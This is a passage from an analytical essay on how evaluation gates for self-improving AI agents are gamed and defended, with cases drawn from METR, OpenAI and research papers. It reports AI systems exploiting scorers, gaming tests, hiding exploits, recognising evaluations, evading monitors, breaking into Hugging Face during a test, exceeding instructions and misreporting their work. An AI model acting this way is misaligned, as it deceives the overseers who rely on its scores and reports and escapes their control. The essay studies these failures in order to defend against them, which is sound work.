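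On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model could solve almost all the problems.

Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the reference solution instead of a reward based on the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed. The inflated scores therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from the training method itself.

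The answers that misled this judge also misled other judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger version | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three judges from different families, who must all agree | 44% | 55% |

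Across all three runs, the panel's average rose from 44% to 65%. Using a larger judge or adding judges helps only if the new judges make different mistakes. These judges seem to have shared a tendency to accept answers that looked right. The wrong answers that got through after training were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average, so length doesn't explain why the judges accepted them.

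Zhou also tested having the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. Seeing a plausible answer first apparently influenced the judge's calculation.

The model's low accuracy made the effect unusually large. Zhou made it answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, specifically to keep accuracy down. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *r* the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge then overstates accuracy by

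(1 − *a*)*f* − *ar* ≤ 1 − *a*

An agent that is right 20% of the time can gain up to 80 points from a judge's mistakes, while one that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10. On a related set of problems where the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap between its judged and actual accuracy after training was about nine points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model's starting accuracy was 89%, and the judge slightly understated how often it was right.

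A nine-point gap would still matter when a gate is used to judge a five-point gain. A candidate could also benefit from the judge's mistakes without being trained against it. Zhou found the same pattern in code and competition mathematics after generating several answers and picking the one the judge scored highest. A proposer that screens its variants with the gate's judge does much the same thing.

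### Recognising a test

A candidate can mislead the gate by behaving differently when it recognises an evaluation, even if it doesn't tamper with the tests or the judge. Suppose the coding agent checks its work carefully when a task looks like a benchmark problem but takes shortcuts in ordinary use. It might solve 65% of the 200 tasks but only 58% of its users' tasks. The gate would promote it over an incumbent that solves 60% of both.

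If a candidate behaves differently when it recognises a test, a paired comparison with the incumbent would correct for this only if the incumbent's behaviour changed by as much. The candidate's behaviour may change more, because a newer model may well be better at recognising tests.

A model may notice that a task is artificial and still solve it exactly as it would have anyway, so recognising a test is not gaming in itself. A team therefore could not use a measured rate of recognition to decide how much of a score to discount. It would need to know how the candidate performs when the signs of a test are missing.

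In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment." METR did not report how often this happened or estimate its effect on the model's performance. The observation is evidence that a current model thinks about being tested, but not that this inflates its scores.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, if a gate detects fewer exploits in one version than in the last, the new version may be more honest or better at hiding them, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

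An agent may also investigate the evaluation itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### How the treatment of cheating decides the result

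A team that detects cheating still has to decide how to score it, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much that decision can matter. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task had ruled out. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

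| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is partly why the middle interval is so wide. METR concluded from the general trend and other benchmark results OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

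The same choice can determine whether a candidate is promoted. Suppose a review of the 200 tasks finds that the candidate cheated on 10 of the 130 it passed. The incumbent failed 6 of those 10 and solved the other 4 honestly.

| How the team scores the cheating | Candidate | Incumbent | Wins and losses | Chance that an equal candidate does at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As successes | 130 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 18 and 8 | 3.8% |
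| Leave those tasks out for both | 120 of 190 | 116 of 190 | 12 and 8 | 25% |
| As failures | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 12 and 12 | 58% |

The candidate passes the 5% rule only if cheating counts as success. A team that chose how to score cheating after seeing these rows could get either decision, so the registered record should define cheating and state how to score it.

Counting cheating as failure is probably the best rule for promotion, since users want the work done and a cheating agent hasn't done it. Leaving out the tasks where the agent cheated favours a candidate that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because its likely failures disappear from the comparison. For a danger threshold, though, counting cheating as failure could be the less cautious choice, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding the exploit may have taken considerable skill.

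All three rules depend on someone noticing the cheating. In a separate progress report, METR (2026) found cheating among apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports a share of 16% for the hardest tasks. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a team rewrites the instructions between the incumbent's run and the candidate's, a difference in cheating may come from the new wording.

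### Ordinary bugs or intent?

A sceptic could reasonably object that most of these cases are ordinary software bugs, and that calling them cheating implies a motive nobody has shown. For example, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent can pass some tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by doing nothing, which presumably involves no plan to deceive the evaluator.

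Bugs can also lower scores, so not every scoring error is a sign of gaming. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by ddkang, reports that OSWorld underestimates agents' performance by 28 percentage points because part of its scoring relies on outdated versions of websites.

Ganesan's experiments also include a loophole that no agent used. The agent that wrote the scorer for one problem accidentally reversed the scale, so answers worse than the best known one would have scored higher. Six other agents then worked on the problem, and none submitted a worse answer to collect the points, though two of them barely tried anything. Elsewhere, his agents reported mistakes they found in the tools he had given them. These agents clearly did not chase points at every opportunity, although others in the same system did exploit lenient scorers.

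Some cases are harder to explain as accidents. The agent that filed hundreds of weak planet claims had first written that doing so would earn extra credit. Wang and colleagues cite a case documented by Anthropic in which a model used an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A bug in a scorer can explain why an exploit worked, but not why the model tried to hide it. But the model may have learned concealment as a habit in training, and researchers can't infer a settled motive directly from its written reasoning.

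I think the objection is right about the benchmark audits, which reveal weak tests but provide almost no evidence of whether a typical agent exploits them deliberately. It matters less for the decision to promote a candidate. Six false wins inflate the candidate's score by the same amount whether they came from a lucky edit or a deliberate exploit, so the team should discount them.

Intent matters more for what the team does next. If an edit triggered the fault by accident, the team can fix the test code, rerun both versions and compare the new results. If the agent went looking for the fault, the team also has reason to doubt the other passes, even if it has found nothing wrong with them.

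## What protects a gate, and what no gate can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fully automatic gate can promote every real improvement and nothing else across all possible candidates, however many exploits a team repairs. The short proof relies on a candidate that a real proposer is unlikely to submit.

### A candidate that defeats any gate

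The proof makes three assumptions:

- An agent is a program, and a candidate can be any program, including one that contains a copy of the gate.
- The gate is also a program. It always finishes, and it answers either "accept" or "reject".
- An agent's true score depends only on what it does, and at least one possible agent scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues call a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Suppose a gate is both, and the incumbent always fails a particular task.

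1. Write a candidate that begins by running the gate on itself, to find out whether the gate would accept it in place of the incumbent. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
2. If the gate's answer is "accept", the candidate fails the task. If the answer is "reject", it solves the task.
3. So if the gate accepts the candidate, it has promoted an agent that is no better than the incumbent, and it isn't sound.
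4. If the gate rejects the candidate, it has turned away an improvement, and it isn't complete.

A better evaluator doesn't help, because the same construction works against the new gate. Giving the gate an easier job doesn't help either. Suppose it only has to find one improvement in a list that contains this candidate followed by copies of the incumbent. If the gate picks the candidate, the candidate fails the task; otherwise, the gate has missed the only improvement.

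Flipping coins doesn't get a gate around this limit, even though the candidate can't know how the coins will land. Suppose a coin-flipping gate is right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Because it always finishes, it flips only a limited number of coins for each candidate. An ordinary program could therefore try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be right about every candidate without any randomness, which the first proof rules out.

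### How much this matters in practice

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, because a gate can reject every candidate to be sound or accept every candidate to be complete. A team that worries most about false promotions can make them rare by rejecting some good candidates, as strict statistical gates do.

The candidate in the proof is also artificial. It behaves well only if the gate rejects it, so it would be useless to a proposer trying to get something promoted. None of the known cases of gaming worked this way. The closest real danger is an agent that behaves well in tests and worse after release, which it can do without a copy of the gate.

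The theorem also requires the gate to be right about every possible program. A gate could fail on this strange candidate and still be right about 99% of those a team submits. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results, which don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates. They acknowledge that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem, a standard 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. The limits don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though the person may still be wrong.

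### What a time limit restores

Real gates stop a test after a set time and consider a finite number of candidates, so a gate can run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the incumbent. If "improvement" means a higher score within the time limit, this gate is sound and always finds an improvement if there is one among the candidates.

The trick from the proof no longer works because it requires the candidate to run the gate first. The gate runs each candidate for up to the full time limit, so it takes longer than the limit to finish. The candidate therefore times out, which counts as a failure.

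The guarantee covers only the score under the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise at every step while true quality falls. For 200 tasks, their construction starts with an agent that solves every task, but always just after the time limit. Each upgrade makes one of these slow solutions fast and breaks another.

| Upgrades | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score at the gate | True score |
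|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the time limit, each upgrade gains one task and loses none, because the task it breaks was already counted as a failure. After 100 upgrades, the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start, even if the candidates were produced without any information about the gate.

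The example is extreme, and if users wouldn't wait for the slow answers, the agent has really improved. But a coding agent might do a milder version of the same thing, skipping slow, careful checks to finish more tasks on time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. It is still unclear how much quality a system could lose if its proposer adapted to that schedule.

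### Requiring a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, sets a much higher standard. It rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If the proof system is reliable, the machine never accepts a rewrite that fails to do so.

A gate that accepts only provable improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every improvement that a given proof system can establish. But no program can list every true improvement, because some depend on the incumbent running forever on a task, and no general method can confirm that it does.

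The practical obstacle is larger, because to use such a gate for a coding agent, someone would have to state mathematically what users want and how they and their software behave. Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaced the proof with benchmark performance (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*).

Candidates can game proofs too. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents, written in the proof language Lean. An agent working on that program could weaken a theorem's statement or add a convenient assumption, and the proof would then succeed without any improvement. *L3M* guards against this by putting the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate permission that the optimising agent doesn't hold.

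### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Evaluator separation is probably the most common defence. The support for it, as for most other defences, is mainly argument and experience with particular systems. For checks for leaked answers and for predicted effects, researchers have also run *ablations*, removing the check and measuring the result.

In *MELD* (2026), a system in which several agents do research together, the evaluators run outside the agents' workspace. The agents can't read the test labels, and the system restores the scoring files before each validation. Ganesan runs every proposer and every scorer in its own fresh container, with no network access by default. The scoring program never relies on an agent's report of what it ran. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the logs outside the agent's sandbox too, in read-only storage, so that the agent can't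 alter them.

A careless configuration can undo this protection. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system in which agents evolve programs and says they cannot access the grader's code. But *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports that CORAL's default session links that code into every agent's workspace with read access, and that its standard instructions point the agent to it. The two papers may describe different versions of CORAL. A team can check its own setup by trying to open the evaluator's files from inside the sandbox.

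*Where Autonomy Belongs* also has a good design for measuring the effect of access to the evaluator's code. It runs the same search with the code readable and with it blocked, then scores the final programs on the original evaluator and on held-out tests. If access raises the original score but not the held-out scores, the agents have used the code to fit the evaluator.

Separation can't correct a bad scoring rule. The agents that exploited Ganesan's scorers never had access to the code and only had to find out what earned points. Separation also hinders honest proposers, because it withholds detailed error messages from failed tests, which can help an agent fix a real bug. Providing a separate set of development tasks with full feedback avoids most of that loss.

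### Hidden and fresh tasks

*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) improved the harnesses of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It divided 361 tasks into three sets with different levels of secrecy. The table shows the average gain across six models, in percentage points.

| Set | Tasks | What the proposer learned | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80 | Full records of every run | 9.9 |
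| Validation | 80 | Average scores only | 8.2 |
| Test | 201 | Nothing until the search ended | 5.4 |

The proposer never saw a validation run, but the gate used the validation scores to decide which harnesses to keep. The measured gain was about 50% larger on the validation set than on the sealed test. Differences between the sets may account for some of the gap, although Yang and colleagues drew both sets at random with the same mix of applications. All six models improved on the sealed test, so the gains were partly real.

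Keeping tasks secret makes a gate's weaknesses harder for a proposer to find but doesn't remove them. Even an "accept" or "reject" reveals a little about the tasks, so they gradually lose their value. Soni's gate therefore does not promote anything based on old tasks alone.

New tasks take work to write and may contain faults, and the incumbent has to be run on them too. Suppose the team replaces 50 of the 200 tasks every few months. A candidate that leads on the 150 old tasks but not on the 50 new ones may have overfitted to the old ones. But with only 50 new tasks, the standard error of the gain on them is about five points, so the comparison would reveal only severe overfitting.

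### Candidates that should fail

A gate that has stopped working can look exactly like a gate that has received only good candidates. Maiorano's gate for a marketing assistant promoted its last 36 builds in a row, and that record alone can't show whether the gate would have rejected a bad one.

Soni deals with this by including deliberately broken versions in his tests. His software must satisfy safety rules, such as never acting without a permission issued for that specific action. An automatic checker examines every state of a simplified model of the software. For each rule it checks, Soni also supplies a model that breaks the rule, and the checker has to find the violation and return the shortest route to it. In these broken models, it found a four-step route around the permission system and a five-step route to using the same permission twice.

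These checks run with the rest of the test suite. If somebody accidentally changed the checker so that it approved everything, the suite would fail.

The gate that decides on the system's own improvements has a simplified model with only 72 possible inputs. The checker caught all five broken versions of this model, including one that promotes a candidate without a verified gain. In a run on real hardware, the gate also rejected a candidate that had lost accuracy. The broken versions show that the decision logic works, but they provide little evidence about whether the evaluator can recognise a bad agent.

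To test the coding agent's gate, the team could submit one copy of the incumbent that skips its final check, one that deletes failing tests, and one that writes a confident summary of unfinished work. If the team submits 20 such candidates and the gate rejects them all, the true pass rate for candidates like these could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 rejections in a row, each requiring a full evaluation. These tests also wouldn't cover failures the team hadn't thought of, though the team can add every bad candidate it discovers the gate has promoted.

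### Checking for leaked answers

A proposer can raise the score by copying answers into the agent's prompt. This is a particular risk in *HarnessEvolve*, which gives the agent the correct answers to its training tasks so that it can produce successful runs to compare with the failed ones. Those answers could easily end up in the harness.

Before the gate tests a proposed edit, a separate model compares the edit with the questions the agent failed. The model rates how much the edit copies those questions and their answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate rejects any edit rated above 0.8. The gate also rejects an edit that adds more than five worked examples to a file. The proposer gets the reason for a rejection and up to three chances to revise the edit.

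The final agent answered 86.9% of a set of telecommunications questions correctly with both checks in place, and 80.1% without them. This ablation used one model and one in-house dataset. It removed both checks together, so some of the 6.8-point difference may come from keeping prompts short.

The rest of the gate was also lenient. In these experiments, an edit needed only to tie on the current batch of 40 tasks and could lose one task on each of the two previous batches. A leak check probably adds less to a gate that uses fresh tasks, since copied answers to old questions don't help there. The check can also miss a leak that the proposer has reworded, and explaining each rejection may make rewording easier.

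### Requiring a change to predict its effects

A score can rise for reasons unrelated to the change. In GUI-HARVEST, a model that edits the harness must therefore write down what the edit will do before anyone tests it. Suppose an agent keeps reporting that it has saved a file while a dialog box is still open. The model might predict that its edit will make the agent close the dialog before reporting success.

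The gate then makes two checks:

- The average score must not fall on either the search tasks or the validation tasks, and it must rise on at least one of the two sets.
- A model compares the prediction with three new runs of each relevant search task and marks it as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Each prediction needs more tasks that support it than contradict it.

Yang and colleagues ran the search again without the second check. The final harness scored 49.4% on the sealed test, compared with 53.2% for the full system, a difference of about eight tasks out of 201. The loop promoted eight edits without the check and seven with it, but the extra promotion didn't lead to a better agent.

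This is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues report only one search for each version, and a second search might have produced a different result. Across three runs, the same agent scored both zero and above zero on 12% to 20% of the tasks, depending on the model. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, diagnosed the failures, wrote the edits and judged the predictions, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

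The evaluation required many task runs, with 480 for each of the 25 candidates in the full search. The search without the prediction check still tested 21 candidates, so most of the runs came from running every task three times. The check could also reject a useful edit that works for a reason its author didn't foresee. That may be acceptable for a small repair, but it would be a poor rule for new model weights, whose effects nobody can list in advance.

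### Reading what the agent did

*ArchEval v0.5* (2026) tests agents on computer hardware design and keeps its official simulator outside their workspace, so they can't edit the simulator or change the official workloads. To catch shortcuts that leave the evaluator untouched, the platform examines its records of each session, which include the agent's tool calls, file changes and, where available, written reasoning.

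In the 200-task example, reviewers can again start with the 26 tasks on which the versions differ, rather than read all 400 runs. Ganesan's system also holds any change to the harness whose gain exceeds a threshold until someone has reviewed it. This would catch a jump of 30 points but not an exploit that adds five points. It also delays the largest real improvements, which a team may be especially keen to ship.

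*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping records of rejected candidates too, because these can reveal a bias in the gate. Suppose a proposer submits two candidates, one that takes harmful actions in 10% of its runs and another in 30%. If the gate picks the second, the selected rate is ten points above the candidates' average of 20%. A team that kept only the winner's records couldn't tell whether the gate had passed over a safer candidate or the proposer hadn't offered one.

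The evidence that reading transcripts helps comes from individual cases, such as the planet-hunting agent that wrote its plan for extra credit in a notebook. An agent that doesn't write its plan down is harder to catch. Training agents to avoid whatever reviewers object to may teach them not to write such plans down.

### Releasing gradually and going back

A team can delay full promotion after a candidate passes. It might first run the candidate in shadow mode, then give it a small share of real work, and replace the incumbent only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the candidate on the tasks users bring.

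Releasing a candidate to a small share of users exposes large failures quickly, but small ones take much longer to detect. Suppose users bring 1,000 tasks a day, the incumbent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, and the candidate handles 5% of all tasks. If the candidate succeeds on only 50%, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting the drop within three or four days. If it succeeds on 58%, the team needs about 80 days to have the same chance. Both estimates assume that the team can tell whether a user's task succeeded.

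Soni requires that the team be able to reverse every promotion in one step. That works well for a prompt or a set of weights, but an agent also creates things that remain after the reversal. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. If the team restores the old version without removing the skill, the old version may start using it. The problem gets worse if a later model has trained on work that used the skill.

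*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites a similarly lasting attack, in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that turned off security checks even on later, harmless tasks. A useful rollback therefore needs a record of everything each version saved and of what later versions built from it. Gong and colleagues also recommend letting the restored system continue learning under test, to see whether the fault returns. No rollback can undo effects outside the system, such as a deleted customer database with no backup.

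The argument for gradual release is strong, but these sources don't compare teams that use it with teams that don't. The main drawbacks are delay and the work of running two versions at once.

### Should the evaluator stay the same?

All these defences are easier to apply if the evaluator doesn't change, as in Soni's system. But a fixed evaluator gradually becomes less useful. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report in a post about their project that long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled because all the strong candidates eventually looked about the same.

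A changing evaluator may become more lenient instead, as graders did in some of the loops that Pu and colleagues reviewed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine tries to avoid both problems by making each new evaluator pass a gate of its own:

1. The search proceeds in periods. During each one, a single frozen evaluator judges all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
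3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on those examples is higher than the current evaluator's. A tie keeps the current one.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents when it needs them.

The deletion mattered, because when Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. To limit rescoring, the Red Queen system changes evaluators less often as the search goes on. An ordinary promotion gate also has to rescore the incumbent after a change of judge.

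The results are mixed. On DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, the system's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. All the held-out scores that Iacob and colleagues report for the two evolved coding agents are multiples of 1/28, so the set may contain only 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks. The new system also seems to differ from the fixed-evaluator search in two ways, since it adds a model that reviews code and lets that reviewer evolve, so a reviewer that stayed fixed might have helped too.

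Four model reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the scientific papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. Every reviewer preferred the best evolved writer, but their standards varied widely, with one accepting 86% of its papers and another only 5%. In proof writing, the best evolved system had the highest average score, but only 48.3% of its proofs were fully correct, compared with 55.0% for a hand-built system.

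The project also produced a stricter reviewer. Earlier reviewers had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. Iacob and colleagues took the AI papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting them, while still testing it on the papers with known decisions. This reviewer treated AI and human papers about equally. The method assumes that the accepted AI papers were bad, so a reviewer could also learn to reject good ones.

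Gong and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent has improved or its judge has become more lenient. The team saves old versions and scores them with both the old and the new evaluator, under the same conditions. In this invented example, the team's log shows a rise from 60% to 68%:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60% | 66% |
| New agent | 62% | 68% |

The old agent gained six points without changing, so only two of the eight points come from the upgrade. If the new agent led by two points under the old evaluator but by ten under the new one, the team would have to find out why. The new evaluator might measure a real strength that the old one missed, or the agent might have learned to score well on it without being better. Human review could help decide which.

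Gong and colleagues argue for this proposal but don't test it in an experiment. The arithmetic is simple, though, and a team that has saved the agents' answers only has to run the evaluators again. An old evaluator can't detect every failure, so Gong and colleagues recommend keeping it for comparison while adding new tests.

The two sides partly agree. Even the Red Queen system freezes its evaluator while it compares agents, and it never changes the examples with known answers. A promotion gate could reasonably keep the evaluator fixed for each decision and treat any change to it as a separate upgrade with its own registered test. The examples with known answers will eventually go out of date too. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these examples limit what the evaluator can learn, so people still have to add new ones as the agents' work changes.

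## Who decides at AI developers, and on what evidence

Even with a good evaluator, people at the company choose the criteria and decide what to do with the results. They may be able to ship a candidate that failed or hold back one that passed. Outsiders rarely learn how companies make these decisions. One of the fullest accounts is OpenAI's 2025 explanation of why it released an update that it began withdrawing four days later.

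### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, reached users on April 24 and 25 and made the model *sycophantic*. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

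| Evidence | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced model designers talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide | Presumably passed, since the user trial normally follows them |
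| A/B test | A small number of users try the new model, and the company compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

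The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, a kind of approval the company had used in training the candidate. The users' approval was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

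OpenAI then had to decide whether what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

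OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said the company had made a mistake in training by focusing too much on short-term feedback. It didn't mention that any tester had raised doubts. The second account makes clear that the company could have stopped the release with evidence it already had.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or a tester's judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It didn't say how many testers would have to object, or who would decide whether their objections were serious enough to block a launch.

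### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed the decision on September 28 after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard. But it sometimes went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

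These two faults would be particularly serious in a coding agent. An agent that tries harder may solve more of the 200 tasks in the running example, partly by taking steps that nobody authorised. If it also leaves those steps out of its report, the user is unlikely to notice them.

OpenAI has published little about the criteria. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article did not name. They may be among the tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the predecessor. Those tests cover whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and what it tells users when its search tool is broken.

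OpenAI hasn't made public how much worse the scores were, or whether it had set a limit before it saw them. "The bar" could be a fixed minimum, a rule against getting worse, or a judgment managers made after reading the results.

Judging by its next release, OpenAI seems unlikely to have a strict rule against a new model being worse than the last one in any respect. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

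The reporting fault resembles one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have been much milder in the new model, and OpenAI may have judged that its safeguards made up for it. If OpenAI published the margin for each test, outsiders could tell whether these explanations hold or the standard was lowered.

The cancellation is still some evidence that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise. Before the GPT-4o update, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Seventeen months later, deception was one reason it cancelled a flagship model. But by then the company had other reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and it was under heavy public scrutiny.

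### Who can overrule whom

For the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI sets out the roles in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

| Who | Role |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Approves the descriptions of possible harms, reviews test results and safeguards, and recommends what to do |
| OpenAI's leadership | Makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation |
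| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees these decisions |
| Employees | Can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can report suspected violations |

The framework's automated tests have registered "indicative thresholds", scores that the company fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. Crossing a threshold does not determine the final finding, which is a judgment about all the evidence. The advisory group also considers how reliable the tests were and can ask for a deeper investigation.

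An update like GPT-4o's would probably have fallen outside this process. The framework covers incremental updates if their capabilities rise unexpectedly, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An update that makes a chatbot flattering doesn't obviously meet either condition. The company therefore decides whether an ordinary update is good enough through the less formal review it described in 2025.

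OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it, which OpenAI introduced along with stricter isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to public release. It says the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how many the group reviews.

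Testing before internal use matters for agents because a model can do damage before any customer has it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. By the time a company tests such a model at a conventional release gate, its own staff may have relied on it for months.

OpenAI also wants a gate on training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model is rewarded for better results). Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI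 models.

### Should people be able to overrule the tests?

The argument for discretion is that people can notice faults that no test measures. If OpenAI had acted on its testers' doubts in April 2025, it would have avoided the GPT-4o episode. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

It is easier to see afterwards that testers' doubts were justified. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers raise doubts about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would question 8 bad ones and 27 good ones. If their doubts automatically blocked an update, more than three good updates would be blocked for each bad one.

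OpenAI could instead use such doubts to start a further test. A tester who finds the model slightly off could collect the conversations that gave that impression, and a colleague could check whether the old version responds the same way. Even a few days of this might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery. If OpenAI recorded each tester's verdict before every release, it could also learn whose doubts tend to be right.

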